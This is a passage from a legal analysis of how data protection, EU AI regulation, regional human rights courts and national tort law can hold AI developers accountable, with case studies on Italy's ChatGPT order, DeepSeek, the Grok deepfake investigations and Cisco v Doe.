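Anyone can report a suspected breach through a complaint tool that the AI Office opened in August. Businesses that build on a model have their own channel, and people who work with a developer can use a confidential one for whistleblowers. But the Act gives complainants no right to compensation and no clear right to a decision. If the AI Office thinks a complaint about a false biography is too minor to pursue, the subject of the biography has no obvious next step under the Act.

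Article 27 of the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some users of high-risk AI systems, but not from the model's developer. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city that uses a model to decide who gets housing benefit must describe how it will use the system, who could be harmed and how, which staff will oversee it, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to a national authority. An ordinary private employer that ranks job applicants with the same model doesn't have to do this assessment.

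The city does not have to do it yet either, because in 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August of that year to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. The right to an explanation of a decision made with a high-risk system is probably delayed too. National governments needed the extra time. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact.

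The same amendments added one prohibition, effective December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of real people without their consent. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is 7 percent of worldwide revenue, more than double the maximum for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. The EU added the ban after the scandal over xAI's Grok, which regulators were already investigating under older laws.

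### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

Convention 108, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1981, was the first binding international treaty on data protection. More than 50 states are parties, including all 46 members of the Council and a few countries elsewhere, such as Argentina and Senegal. The United States and China are not parties. Each party must put certain principles into its national law, including fair collection, accuracy, and a person's right to have unlawfully held data corrected or deleted. A 2001 protocol requires its parties to have independent regulators.

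A modernised version, often called Convention 108+, has been open for signature since 2018. It would let people challenge fully automated decisions about them. It does not yet have the 38 ratifications it needs, so the 1981 text still applies.

The EU's 1995 data protection directive was meant to give substance to the principles of Convention 108, and the GDPR replaced that directive in 2018. The EU Charter also makes data protection a fundamental right in itself. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and remains a party to the convention.

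The GDPR applies to a foreign company that offers services to people in the EU. Its duties start when the company first collects someone's data, so they cover training. A person can complain to a regulator for free, go to court if the regulator does nothing for three months, and separately sue the company for compensation. A campaign group can act on their behalf. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

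Regulators can also order a company to stop using data or to delete it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, advised in December 2024 that if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order the developer to delete the training data or even the model. This partly solves the problem of the patient whose diagnosis stays in a model after the developer deletes the messages it copied.

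The teacher in Winnipeg would also have stronger protection in Cork, because the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate. ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his sons, and included true details about his family. In March 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a complaint under this rule on his behalf, asking Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model. OpenAI can block a sentence about Holmen fairly easily, but correcting what a model has learned about one person is much harder.

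### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It found that OpenAI had not told people what data it collected, had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data at scale to train its models, gave out inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. Ten days earlier, a fault had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

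OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante set conditions for lifting its order, and the service returned on April 28. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it uses personal data in training, created a form for Europeans to object to that use, offered to delete inaccurate information about a person, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. Users everywhere could also turn off their chat history to keep new chats out of training.

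In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million and told OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times what the company had earned in Italy over the period in question. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

OpenAI therefore owes nothing, but the changes it made in April 2023 outlasted the fine. It made them in response to the emergency order, which cut it off from a large European market while other regulators were considering the same step. Such an order is harder to issue now. OpenAI has had its European base in Dublin since February 2024, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads most GDPR cases against it, and other national regulators can act alone only in urgent cases and for up to three months.

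### DeepSeek and a company that denies the law applies

The Garante tried the same approach with DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, days after the Chinese company's chatbot became popular worldwide, the Garante asked what data DeepSeek collected, from where, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On January 30 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation.

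DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores at about the same time. Pressure was effective through the app stores because DeepSeek had no office or significant assets in the EU. Berlin's regulator openly went through the stores in June 2025, when it reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content because it sent users' data to China. The regulator left the companies to decide whether to remove the app.

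DeepSeek has changed less for European privacy regulators than OpenAI did. It made more concessions to Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts. In South Korea, it stopped new downloads in February 2025 after the privacy regulator intervened, and resumed them that April with a revised privacy policy. Evidently, a company without an office in a country can still comply with its regulators if it wants access to the market enough.

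### The Grok investigations

In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. X first limited the feature to paying customers. In mid-January it said it had blocked Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

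Four European investigations followed, under three kinds of law.

| Regulator and law | Announced in 2026 | Company | Main question | Maximum fine, as a share of worldwide revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, UK Online Safety Act | January 12 | X | Did X assess and reduce the risk of illegal images? | 10% |
| European Commission, Digital Services Act | January 26 | X | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok? | 6% |
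| UK Information Commissioner's Office, data protection law | February 3 | X and xAI | Was the use of personal data in building and running Grok lawful? | 4% |
| Irish Data Protection Commission, GDPR | February 17 | X | Did X have a legal basis, built-in safeguards and an impact assessment? | 4% |

The online safety laws were written for platforms where users share things with one another, so they cover Grok on X but not necessarily Grok by itself. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, said in February that it could not investigate illegal images made with xAI's standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act mostly does not cover chatbots that talk only to one user and do not search the web. It could pursue xAI only over age checks for pornography. British data protection law does not have this gap, and the Information Commissioner's inquiry covers how xAI developed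 Grok as well as how people used it.

Ofcom has used its powers to demand information and, according to Digital Policy Alert, tested Grok on X in February and March. It found that some age-restricted pornography was open to accounts that had not proved their age. X fixed this fault, which was unrelated to the reports about Grok. On October 14 Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content so that it could finish sooner, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). If X is found to have broken the law and doesn't stop, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block X, though Ofcom describes the bar for this as high.

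The Irish inquiry examines four articles of the GDPR, including the duties to build privacy into a product's design and to carry out an impact assessment before risky processing (Data Protection Commission, 2026). These duties apply before anyone is harmed, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that X intended anyone to make such images, only that the company failed to prepare properly.

The European Commission had still not decided its case by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok, although large platforms must assess the risks of their services and related systems. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should make clear that platforms can't leave built-in services out of their assessments.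 Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needed a new ban on "nudification" tools more than it needed to enforce its existing laws.

The evidence so far partly justifies that doubt. The older laws covered most of what happened on X, and neither the Commission nor Ofcom has reached a final decision after eleven months of investigation. But the new ban fills the gap Ofcom described, at least within the EU, because it applies to the image generator itself and not only to the platform where people post the results.

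X's January changes came before any regulator had ruled, and they did not fully work. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that the service still hosted explicit AI-generated images. X also faced pressure beyond these four cases. European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised AI Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and that French police had searched X's Paris offices in a criminal investigation. The changes therefore cannot be credited to European regulators alone.

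### Fines that wait and changes that don't

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on companies of all kinds but has collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it is payable, and companies can appeal for years. Some of the money will presumably be collected eventually, but a developer planning its next model can treat a GDPR fine as a distant cost.

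Regulators often get faster results by asking companies to change what they do. In August 2024 the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and within weeks X agreed to stop using the posts it had collected that summer. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing Politico, reports that in November 2026 X suspended training on information about other people that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered, after the Irish regulator asked it to.

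Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) secured changes to data practices at ten AI developers, according to an October report by Stan (2026), *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. Some earlier changes, at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta, included stopping the use of data until the company could meet its legal obligations (ICO, *We're influencing change to AI products and services*, 2026). The regulator's requests work partly because it could issue an order if a company refused. However, outsiders see little of the bargaining, and people whose data a developer has already used gain nothing from a promise about the next model.

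### Whether this is human rights enforcement

One objection to counting these laws as human rights mechanisms is that they regulate products and data. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its power to harmonise the internal market, and the Act resembles EU product safety law, which relies on documentation, testing and recalls. An AI Office official who reviews a developer's file checks whether the company followed a procedure, without having to decide whether it violated a particular person's rights. Any fine goes to the public budget.

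The objection is strong when applied to the chapter on general-purpose models. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the Act's stated aims, but the chapter gives affected people no remedy, and the code of practice leaves most rights to the developer's judgment. A company could comply fully even if its model discriminated against thousands of job applicants, as long as the harm was not systemic.

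This objection is much weaker against the GDPR. Convention 108 is a treaty about individuals' rights, and the GDPR gives individuals the right to complain, go to court and claim damages. Privacy also overlaps with other rights. The Garante acted partly to protect children, and the Grok inquiries concern the dignity and safety of the people in the images. Data protection law still offers little to a low-paid data labeller or a worker replaced by a model, and a user in Nairobi has to rely on Kenya's own data protection law.

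The treaty connection also makes the GDPR harder to weaken than the AI Act. The EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules through ordinary legislation and could weaken the rest the same way. In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the GDPR too, partly to make it easier to train AI on personal data. But all 27 member states are parties to Convention 108, and the Charter, which has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties, protects personal data. If the EU cut the GDPR below those standards, the Court of Justice could strike down the change. A government that neglects a UN committee's recommendation does not face that risk.

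## Regional human rights courts and the duty to regulate companies

A judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg binds the state that loses the case, whereas a state that disregards a UN committee's Views risks a poor compliance grade. The Court applies the European Convention on Human Rights, to which all 46 members of the Council of Europe are parties. Anyone who claims that one of those states has violated their Convention rights can apply, whatever their nationality, after trying the national courts.

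The European Court of Human Rights hears cases only against states, so it would reject an application against Mistral or xAI without examining what the company did. Companies can bring cases, and in July 2025 Google won one against Russia, which had fined it for not removing political content from YouTube.

The European Court of Human Rights treats the duty to protect people from private parties as one of a state's "positive obligations". An early case involving the internet is *K.U. v. Finland* (2008). In March 1999 someone placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, with a link to his picture and a claim that he wanted an intimate relationship. A man wrote to the boy offering to meet. The service provider refused to reveal who had posted the advertisement, and the Finnish courts found that no law let them order it to. The Court held that Finland had violated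 Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life, because it had made the act a crime but provided no means of identifying the offender.

### What the state knew

A state answers only for dangers that it knew or should have known about. Finland argued that the internet was still new in 1999. The Court replied that the potential for criminals to exploit online anonymity was already well known, as was the problem of child sexual abuse.

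The Court's *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025) concerns the state's knowledge of a much less certain danger. For decades criminal groups, businesses and individuals dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste around Naples and Caserta, mostly on private land. About 2.9 million people live in the affected area. Prosecutors were investigating by the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996. A year later an informer told another commission about the systematic burial of waste, but his testimony remained a state secret until 2013.

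Italy argued that nobody had proved that the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness, but the Court did not require such proof. It held that when the authorities have long known of a general risk, uncertainty about its exact effects does not remove their duty, because much of that duty is to find out what the effects are. Otherwise a state could escape responsibility by failing to investigate. By the same reasoning, a government that knows chatbots may be encouraging suicides could not defend itself by saying it has never collected the figures.

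### What it could reasonably have done

In *K.U.*, the Court said that it would not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, but it found that a law on identifying offenders was well within Finland's power.

A state can fail in its duty to protect people even when its laws are adequate, if officials do not enforce them. In the Court's *Volodina v. Russia (No. 2)* (2021), a woman's intimate photographs appeared on fake social media profiles, for which she blamed her former partner. She also received death threats and found a tracking device in her bag. The Court said that states must have adequate laws against such violence, take reasonable measures against a real and immediate risk that it will recur, and investigate effectively. Russian criminal law covered what had happened, but the police took almost two years to open a case and never asked Instagram who owned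 the fake accounts. They eventually established that the former partner had created some of the profiles, then dropped the case because the time limit for prosecution had passed.

Italy had broader duties because the danger was broader. It had to map the pollution, study its effects on health, act against the dumping and tell residents what they were exposed to. Most of the measures Italy cited dated from 2013 or later, about two decades after it learned of the problem.

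### How much discretion it had

States have a "margin of appreciation", or room to choose their own methods, that varies with the harm. Grave attacks on a person's private life call for effective criminal law, while civil remedies may be enough for lesser ones. In the Italian case, the Court accepted that the authorities had wide latitude over a very complex problem, but it checked whether they had acted promptly and in a coordinated way.

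A government therefore runs a greater legal risk by doing nothing, or acting very late, than by choosing one sensible method over another. It could probably choose between mandatory testing, liability rules and a licensing system for AI developers, but it would find it much harder to defend having no rules against a serious harm it knew about.

### A case about AI-generated sexual images

Suppose a man uses an image generator to make sexual pictures of a colleague, Elena, from her holiday photographs, and posts them anonymously. She lives outside the EU, in a Council of Europe state whose criminal law covers only real intimate photographs. The police tell her there is no offence to investigate. She asks a court to make the developer reveal who created the images, but the court says it has no power to do so. She appeals as far as she can, arguing at each stage that the state is failing to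 protect her private life.

In *Volodina* the European Court of Human Rights held that an applicant who has pursued one apparently effective remedy need not also try others that are no more likely to succeed. The applicant has four months after the last national decision to apply to the Court, and there is no fee.

Most applications fail at the admissibility stage, often because the applicant missed the deadline or skipped a national court. Elena did neither, and she is plainly a victim because the pictures are of her. The Court would then send the case to the government for a reply, and the two sides could settle.

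If they did not, Elena would have a strong case. *K.U.* covers the failure to identify the man. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the Court ruled against Sweden because its law gave no remedy to a girl whose stepfather had hidden a camera to film her undressing. That gap in the law is close to the one in Elena's case. Her weakest argument would be that the state should have made the developer build a filter, because the government could say that it was free to choose its own method. The Court has not yet decided such a claim.

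The government could not avoid responsibility by telling Elena to sue the developer. Finland made a similar argument, and the Court held that the boy needed a remedy against the person who had placed the advertisement.

The table compares how long the Finnish case took with an estimate for Elena, which assumes that her national proceedings take as long as the Finnish ones. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2025*, the Court has cut the average time for what it calls "impact" cases from 64 to 28 months. The first case on AI-generated images would probably count as an impact case.

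| Stage | *K.U. v. Finland* | Elena |
|---|---|---|
| National proceedings | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Applying to Strasbourg | 4 months | up to 4 months |
| Waiting for judgment | 6 years 11 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Judgment becomes final | 3 months | 3 months |
| Total | almost 10 years | about 5 years 4 months |

An ordinary case can take much longer. The Court still had 53,450 cases pending at the end of 2025, and the Italian applicants waited about ten years.

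Compensation would be modest. The Finnish boy received €3,000, and Volodina received €7,500 plus about €5,400 for costs. The state pays, normally within three months of the judgment becoming final, and the developer owes nothing under the judgment.

The Committee of Ministers, in which all 46 governments sit, then supervises how the state carries out the judgment. The state submits a plan for helping the applicant and preventing similar violations. Volodina first learned that the police had closed her case from the plan Russia filed after an earlier judgment in her favour. Supervision can take years. In 2012 the Court ruled against Italy over uncollected rubbish in the same region as the toxic dumping, and ten years later the Committee was still noting problems. The Committee can send a state that refuses to comply back to the Court, and in extreme cases the Council can expel a member. It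 expelled Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and Russia has since stopped carrying out the Court's judgments.

### How a judgment reaches the developer

Elena's case would affect a developer through the law her state passed afterwards. That law could usefully follow Finland's, which since January 2004 has let courts order whoever runs a server to identify the sender of an apparently criminal message, under threat of a fine. Elena's state might make AI-generated sexual images a crime and give its courts a similar power over developers. A developer that ignored such an order would face a national judge.

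Finland passed its law while the boy's case was pending, about five years before the judgment, so the Court was not solely responsible for it. Governments sometimes fix a gap in the law because they expect to lose a case. The remedy also depends on the developer having information to hand over, and there would be no account to trace if the man ran an open model on his own laptop.

A judgment formally binds only the state that lost, but other governments and national judges follow the Court's reading of the Convention. A ruling against a small country could therefore lead to new duties for developers in Britain or France.

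No application to the European Court of Human Rights about an AI developer was publicly known by early December 2026, though the Court does not publicise most applications when they arrive. Because national proceedings take time, a complaint about the Grok images of January 2026 is unlikely to have reached the Court yet. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Court's registry, described case law on AI as still in its initial stages. The best-known judgment, *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), concerns a government's use of AI. Moscow police had used facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester.

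### Catastrophic AI risk and the right to life

Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life, and a living person can complain under it that the state has failed to protect them from a "real and imminent" risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten humanity's existence. They rely on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. Under this principle, scientific uncertainty does not justify waiting to act against a grave danger.

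The Italian judgment helps this argument. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, highlights its focus on the right to life. The Court applied Article 2 to a danger from many private sources, without proof that it had made any one applicant ill. Governments would also find it hard to deny knowing about the AI risk. In November 2023 Britain, France and 26 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they said that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

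The Court's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) goes further on future harm. An association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The Court held that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection from the serious effects of climate change. States must therefore adopt and apply rules capable of limiting future and possibly irreversible damage, and Switzerland had not quantified how much it could still emit. The Court did not examine the case under Article 2, the right to life, but Wadud (2024), in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, reads the judgment as setting a liberal "foreseeable risk" standard for that right. Applied to AI, the ruling suggests that a state should limit dangerous capabilities and check that developers comply.

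The greatest obstacle is finding someone who can bring the case. Four of the Swiss women also applied as individuals. They had medical certificates about the effects of heat, and one had collapsed in her doctor's waiting room on a hot day, but the Court held that none of them was a victim. Since climate change affects everyone to some degree, the Court requires individuals to show a high intensity of exposure, as a University of Victoria (2026) case summary explains, and a pressing need for protection. People who fear a future violation of any kind can apply only in "highly exceptional circumstances", with convincing evidence that it will affect them personally. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control would threaten almost everyone, so it is hard to imagine who could prove special exposure in advance.

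The Swiss association succeeded where the individuals failed because the Court created a special rule for associations in climate cases. The following year, the Court refused to apply that rule to the Italian associations because it was limited to climate change. A group bringing a case about AI would need the Court to extend the rule beyond climate cases.

The evidence of catastrophic risk from AI is also weaker than the evidence on climate change. Heatwaves already kill people, and scientists can measure how emissions make them worse, whereas experts disagree enormously about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The Court's idea of an "imminent" risk includes closeness in time and place, which was easier to see in the case of the residents near Naples, who had lived among the waste for years.

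Another difficulty is whether the state's action would have made a difference. *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations* (Stoyanova, 2024) treats causation as central to whether a state has breached such duties. A Slovenian law on AI testing would do little about a model trained in California. Switzerland lost when it made a similar argument based on its small share of world emissions, but every country emits greenhouse gases, while very few have a frontier developer.

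Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, and France, where Mistral is based, are therefore the most promising defendants. The registry's paper on AI opens with a line from a 2008 judgment against Britain over police DNA records, in which the Court said that a state claiming a pioneering role in new technology "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". But only people within those countries' jurisdiction could bring such a case. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the Court ruled that six young people in Portugal could not bring a case against 32 other states over those states' emissions. A resident of Lisbon probably could not bring one against Britain over a model trained in London.

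Article 2 is best read as already requiring states to take some action on catastrophic AI risk, at least by investigating it and regulating dangerous development. It almost certainly does not require a ban, because states have a margin of appreciation. But the Court can rarely enforce this duty before people die. In 1993 a methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities. Turkey lost the case, *Öneryıldız v. Turkey*, in 2004. Ignored warnings about an AI system would make an equally strong case after a disaster, but the judgment would come too late to prevent it.

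### The Inter-American system

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, in Costa Rica, can rule against about twenty Latin American and Caribbean states. Individuals, or campaign groups acting on behalf of victims, must first petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which may refer the case to the Court.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has written more about companies than its European counterpart. *Miskito Divers v. Honduras* (2021) concerned 42 Indigenous divers whom lobster fishing companies had repeatedly sent down without proper equipment or training. Many died, and others were paralysed. Honduras accepted responsibility in a settlement, which the Court approved. The Court held that Honduras had failed to regulate and inspect a dangerous industry. Drawing on the UN Guiding Principles, it added that states should make companies adopt human rights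 policies, carry out due diligence and repair the harm they cause. A government could apply these requirements to an AI developer with few changes. The case took about 17 years from the 2004 petition to the judgment.

The Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is more specific. Under the opinion, states should pass laws requiring companies to carry out due diligence throughout their value chains and disclose their emissions, and should guard against companies' undue influence over politics and regulation. The opinion would be directly relevant to a data centre in Brazil or Chile. For other AI harms, it is useful mainly as an example of how detailed the duty to regulate can be.

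These standards may reach companies faster than European ones because the Inter-American Court expects national judges to check their own laws against the American Convention on Human Rights and the Court's interpretation of it. A judge in Bogotá could apply the reasoning in *Miskito Divers* in an ordinary case without waiting for a ruling against Colombia.

The United States signed the American Convention in 1977 but never ratified it or accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and Canada has not joined the Convention. The Commission can still examine petitions against both under the 1948 American Declaration of the Rights and Duties of Man. In 2011 it found that the United States had violated the Declaration by failing to protect Jessica Lenahan and her three daughters from her estranged husband. The girls had died after he abducted them and the police ignored her calls to enforce a restraining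 order. The parents of an American teenager harmed by a chatbot could make a similar argument if regulators had ignored clear warnings and the courts had turned the parents away. The US government does not regard the Commission's recommendations as binding, so a finding in the parents' favour would mainly help persuade Congress or a state legislature.

### The African system

Every African Union member except Morocco is a party to the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights accepts complaints from groups that are not victims themselves, so it would not reject a complaint on the ground that defeated the four Swiss women. In 2001 it upheld a complaint by a Nigerian and an American organisation over oil pollution in Ogoniland, where a state company was working with Shell. It found that Nigeria had failed to protect residents from the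 oil companies. The Commission's decisions are recommendations.

The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights issues binding judgments. In 2023 it held Côte d'Ivoire responsible for failing to prevent the dumping of toxic waste around Abidjan from a ship chartered by the trading company Trafigura. But individuals and campaign groups can bring a case against a state only if it has made a declaration allowing them to. Fewer than ten states have such a declaration in force, and several have withdrawn theirs.

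The Commission began work on AI earlier than most human rights bodies. In 2021 it passed a resolution calling for a study of AI, robotics and other new technologies, and urged states to make sure that imported AI suits African needs. In a 2025 resolution, which like the first does not bind developers, it decided to draft guidelines to help states monitor whether technology companies protect the integrity of information, including through independent fact-checking.

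Kenya has not made the declaration that lets individuals take cases directly to the African Court, so a user in Nairobi harmed by an American chatbot could complain to the African Commission but not directly to the Court. The complaint would have to be about Kenya's failure to regulate the chatbot, because the United States is outside the African system. A finding against Kenya could lead it to pass a stricter law, but Kenya would then have to enforce that law against a company with few assets in the country.

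## Lawsuits against companies in national courts

Unlike a regional human rights court, a national court can order an AI developer to pay damages or change a product, and can seize its assets if it refuses. Victims have relied on human rights in lawsuits against companies through a statute that lets courts hear claims under international law, a constitution that binds private companies, and negligence law that judges interpret using human rights standards.

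### The Alien Tort Statute before 2026

The American Alien Tort Statute of 1789 was for decades the best known of these. It gives federal courts jurisdiction over lawsuits by foreigners for wrongs that violate international law. Congress passed it with diplomats in mind, after someone assaulted a French legation secretary in Philadelphia and a New York constable entered the Dutch ambassador's house to arrest a servant. No federal court could hear either complaint. Almost nobody used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court let the family of a murdered Paraguayan teenager sue the police official who had tortured him.

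Lawyers then began suing companies under the Alien Tort Statute. In *Sosa* (2004), a case about the abduction of a Mexican doctor, the US Supreme Court said that judges could recognise a new claim if the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and if it was prudent for a court to act without Congress. The Court never found a claim that met this test, and it narrowed the statute's reach three times in the next 17 years.

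In *Kiobel* (2013), Nigerians accused Shell's parent companies of helping the Nigerian army attack people in Ogoniland. The US Supreme Court held that the Alien Tort Statute does not cover wrongs committed abroad. In *Jesner* (2018), victims of attacks in Israel and the Palestinian territories sued Jordan's Arab Bank for allegedly moving money to armed groups through New York. The Court ruled out suits against foreign companies under the statute. In *Nestlé v. Doe* (2021), six Malians who said traffickers had taken them as children to work on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire sued Nestlé USA and Cargill, which bought cocoa from such farms and supported them. The Court held that making general business decisions in the United States was not enough to bring the case under the statute.

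The most plausible remaining defendant was an American company that had done the harmful work itself in the United States. Cisco fit that description, and so does a developer that trains a model in California and sells it to a repressive government.

### Cisco v. Doe

In 2011, members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the networking equipment maker Cisco over a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) sets out their allegations, which no court has tested at trial. Cisco allegedly won contracts to design the system by promising to serve China's campaign against Falun Gong. Its engineers in San Jose allegedly built tools that identified followers by their internet activity, and later added video surveillance that works with facial recognition. Chinese officials allegedly used the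 information to find and arrest thousands of people and to pressure them during torture.

On June 23, 2026, the Court dismissed the claims by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that any such lawsuit affects foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because the judge must decide whether foreign officials committed atrocities. She added that only Congress should create rights to sue. Under the Court's recent decisions, one good reason to leave the matter to Congress is enough to reject a new claim. Such a reason will always exist in these cases, so new claims under the statute are a "null set". This also rules out suing a company for assisting a violation, because nobody can sue for the violation itself.

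One plaintiff had also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows claims against a person who "subjects" someone to torture. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the word does not cover people who merely help the torturer.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had overruled *Sosa* without admitting it. Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* makes the same criticism. Barrett answered that nobody could have relied on a right to sue that the Court had never granted, but she acknowledged in a footnote that many plaintiffs had obtained large settlements. Companies had reason to settle because, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (2026) points out,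 these suits were expensive to defend and could last for years whatever their merits. This bargaining power is the main thing victims have lost.

### What is left for claims against AI developers

Suppose a government uses an American model to find dissidents by searching private messages, and its police then torture them. Barrett left alone the three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789, which are piracy, offences against ambassadors and violations of safe conduct, but none of these covers the torture of dissidents. The torture statute covers only individuals, as the Court decided in 2012, and only those acting with a foreign state's authority. An executive who ordered torture might be liable under it, but one who sold the software would not be.

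Victims can still sue under ordinary tort law, because *Cisco* concerned only claims based on international law. Villagers from Aceh in Indonesia sued ExxonMobil in 2001 over killings and torture by soldiers guarding its gas plant. They settled in 2023, shortly before a trial on ordinary claims such as battery and wrongful death. A dissident could try to bring similar claims against an AI developer, but would have to show that the developer owed a duty to strangers abroad and should have foreseen what the police would do. Foreign law may govern the claim, and the time limit for suing is often only a few years.

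Congress could also create the missing right with a short statute. Until it does, even plaintiffs' past victories are uncertain. In 2024 a jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, and in July 2026 CACI relied on *Cisco* in its appeal.

### Forced labour at a Canadian-owned mine

Canada's Supreme Court reached the opposite conclusion in *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020). Three Eritrean refugees said that their government had conscripted them and forced them to work at the Bisha mine, in which Nevsun, a Vancouver company, owned a majority stake. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia for ordinary torts and for violating customary international law's prohibitions on forced labour, slavery, cruel treatment and crimes against humanity. Customary international law consists of unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding.

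The Court held, by five votes to four, that customary international law is automatically part of Canadian common law and that the claims were not bound to fail just because the defendant was a company. It did not decide whether Nevsun was liable. The parties settled later that year on undisclosed terms, so no Canadian court has yet had to decide what duties a company has under customary international law.

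The decision could matter for AI if, for example, a developer's contractor used prisoners or conscripts to label data. It would be much less useful in a case about privacy or a biased hiring model, because the Court was concerned with the most serious prohibitions in international law.

### Parent companies and published promises

In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued the Zambian operator of a copper mine and its London-based parent, Vedanta, over water pollution from the mine. Their claim was for negligence and did not depend on any treaty.

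In a case against Vedanta, the UK Supreme Court held that owning a subsidiary does not in itself make a parent responsible for its conduct. The parent may owe a duty of care to outsiders if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of the subsidiary's work. Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and said it trained staff in them and monitored compliance, which was enough to make the claim arguable. The companies settled in January 2021 without admitting liability.

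The reasoning could extend to AI because the Court applied general negligence principles and made no special rule for parent companies. If a developer publishes safety standards and says it enforces them on its data-labelling contractor or on businesses using its model, claimants can use this as evidence that it took on responsibility. This gives developers a reason to publish less, though laws requiring disclosure would reduce that incentive.

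### How human rights shape a duty of care

Negligence law leaves judges to decide what a careful company would do, and human rights can influence their decision. In the climate case that Milieudefensie (Friends of the Earth Netherlands) brought against Shell, the Hague Court of Appeal (2024) reasoned that the values in human rights treaties matter so much to society that judges can take them into account when they apply open-ended rules between private parties. Dutch lawyers call this "indirect horizontal effect".

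The court applied the unwritten standard of proper conduct in Dutch tort law. It considered how serious the danger was, how much Shell contributed to it and how far Shell could help to reduce it. It relied on the rights to life and private life in the European Convention, and on the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD Guidelines, both of which Shell had endorsed. It concluded that Shell has to limit its emissions even where no statute requires it.

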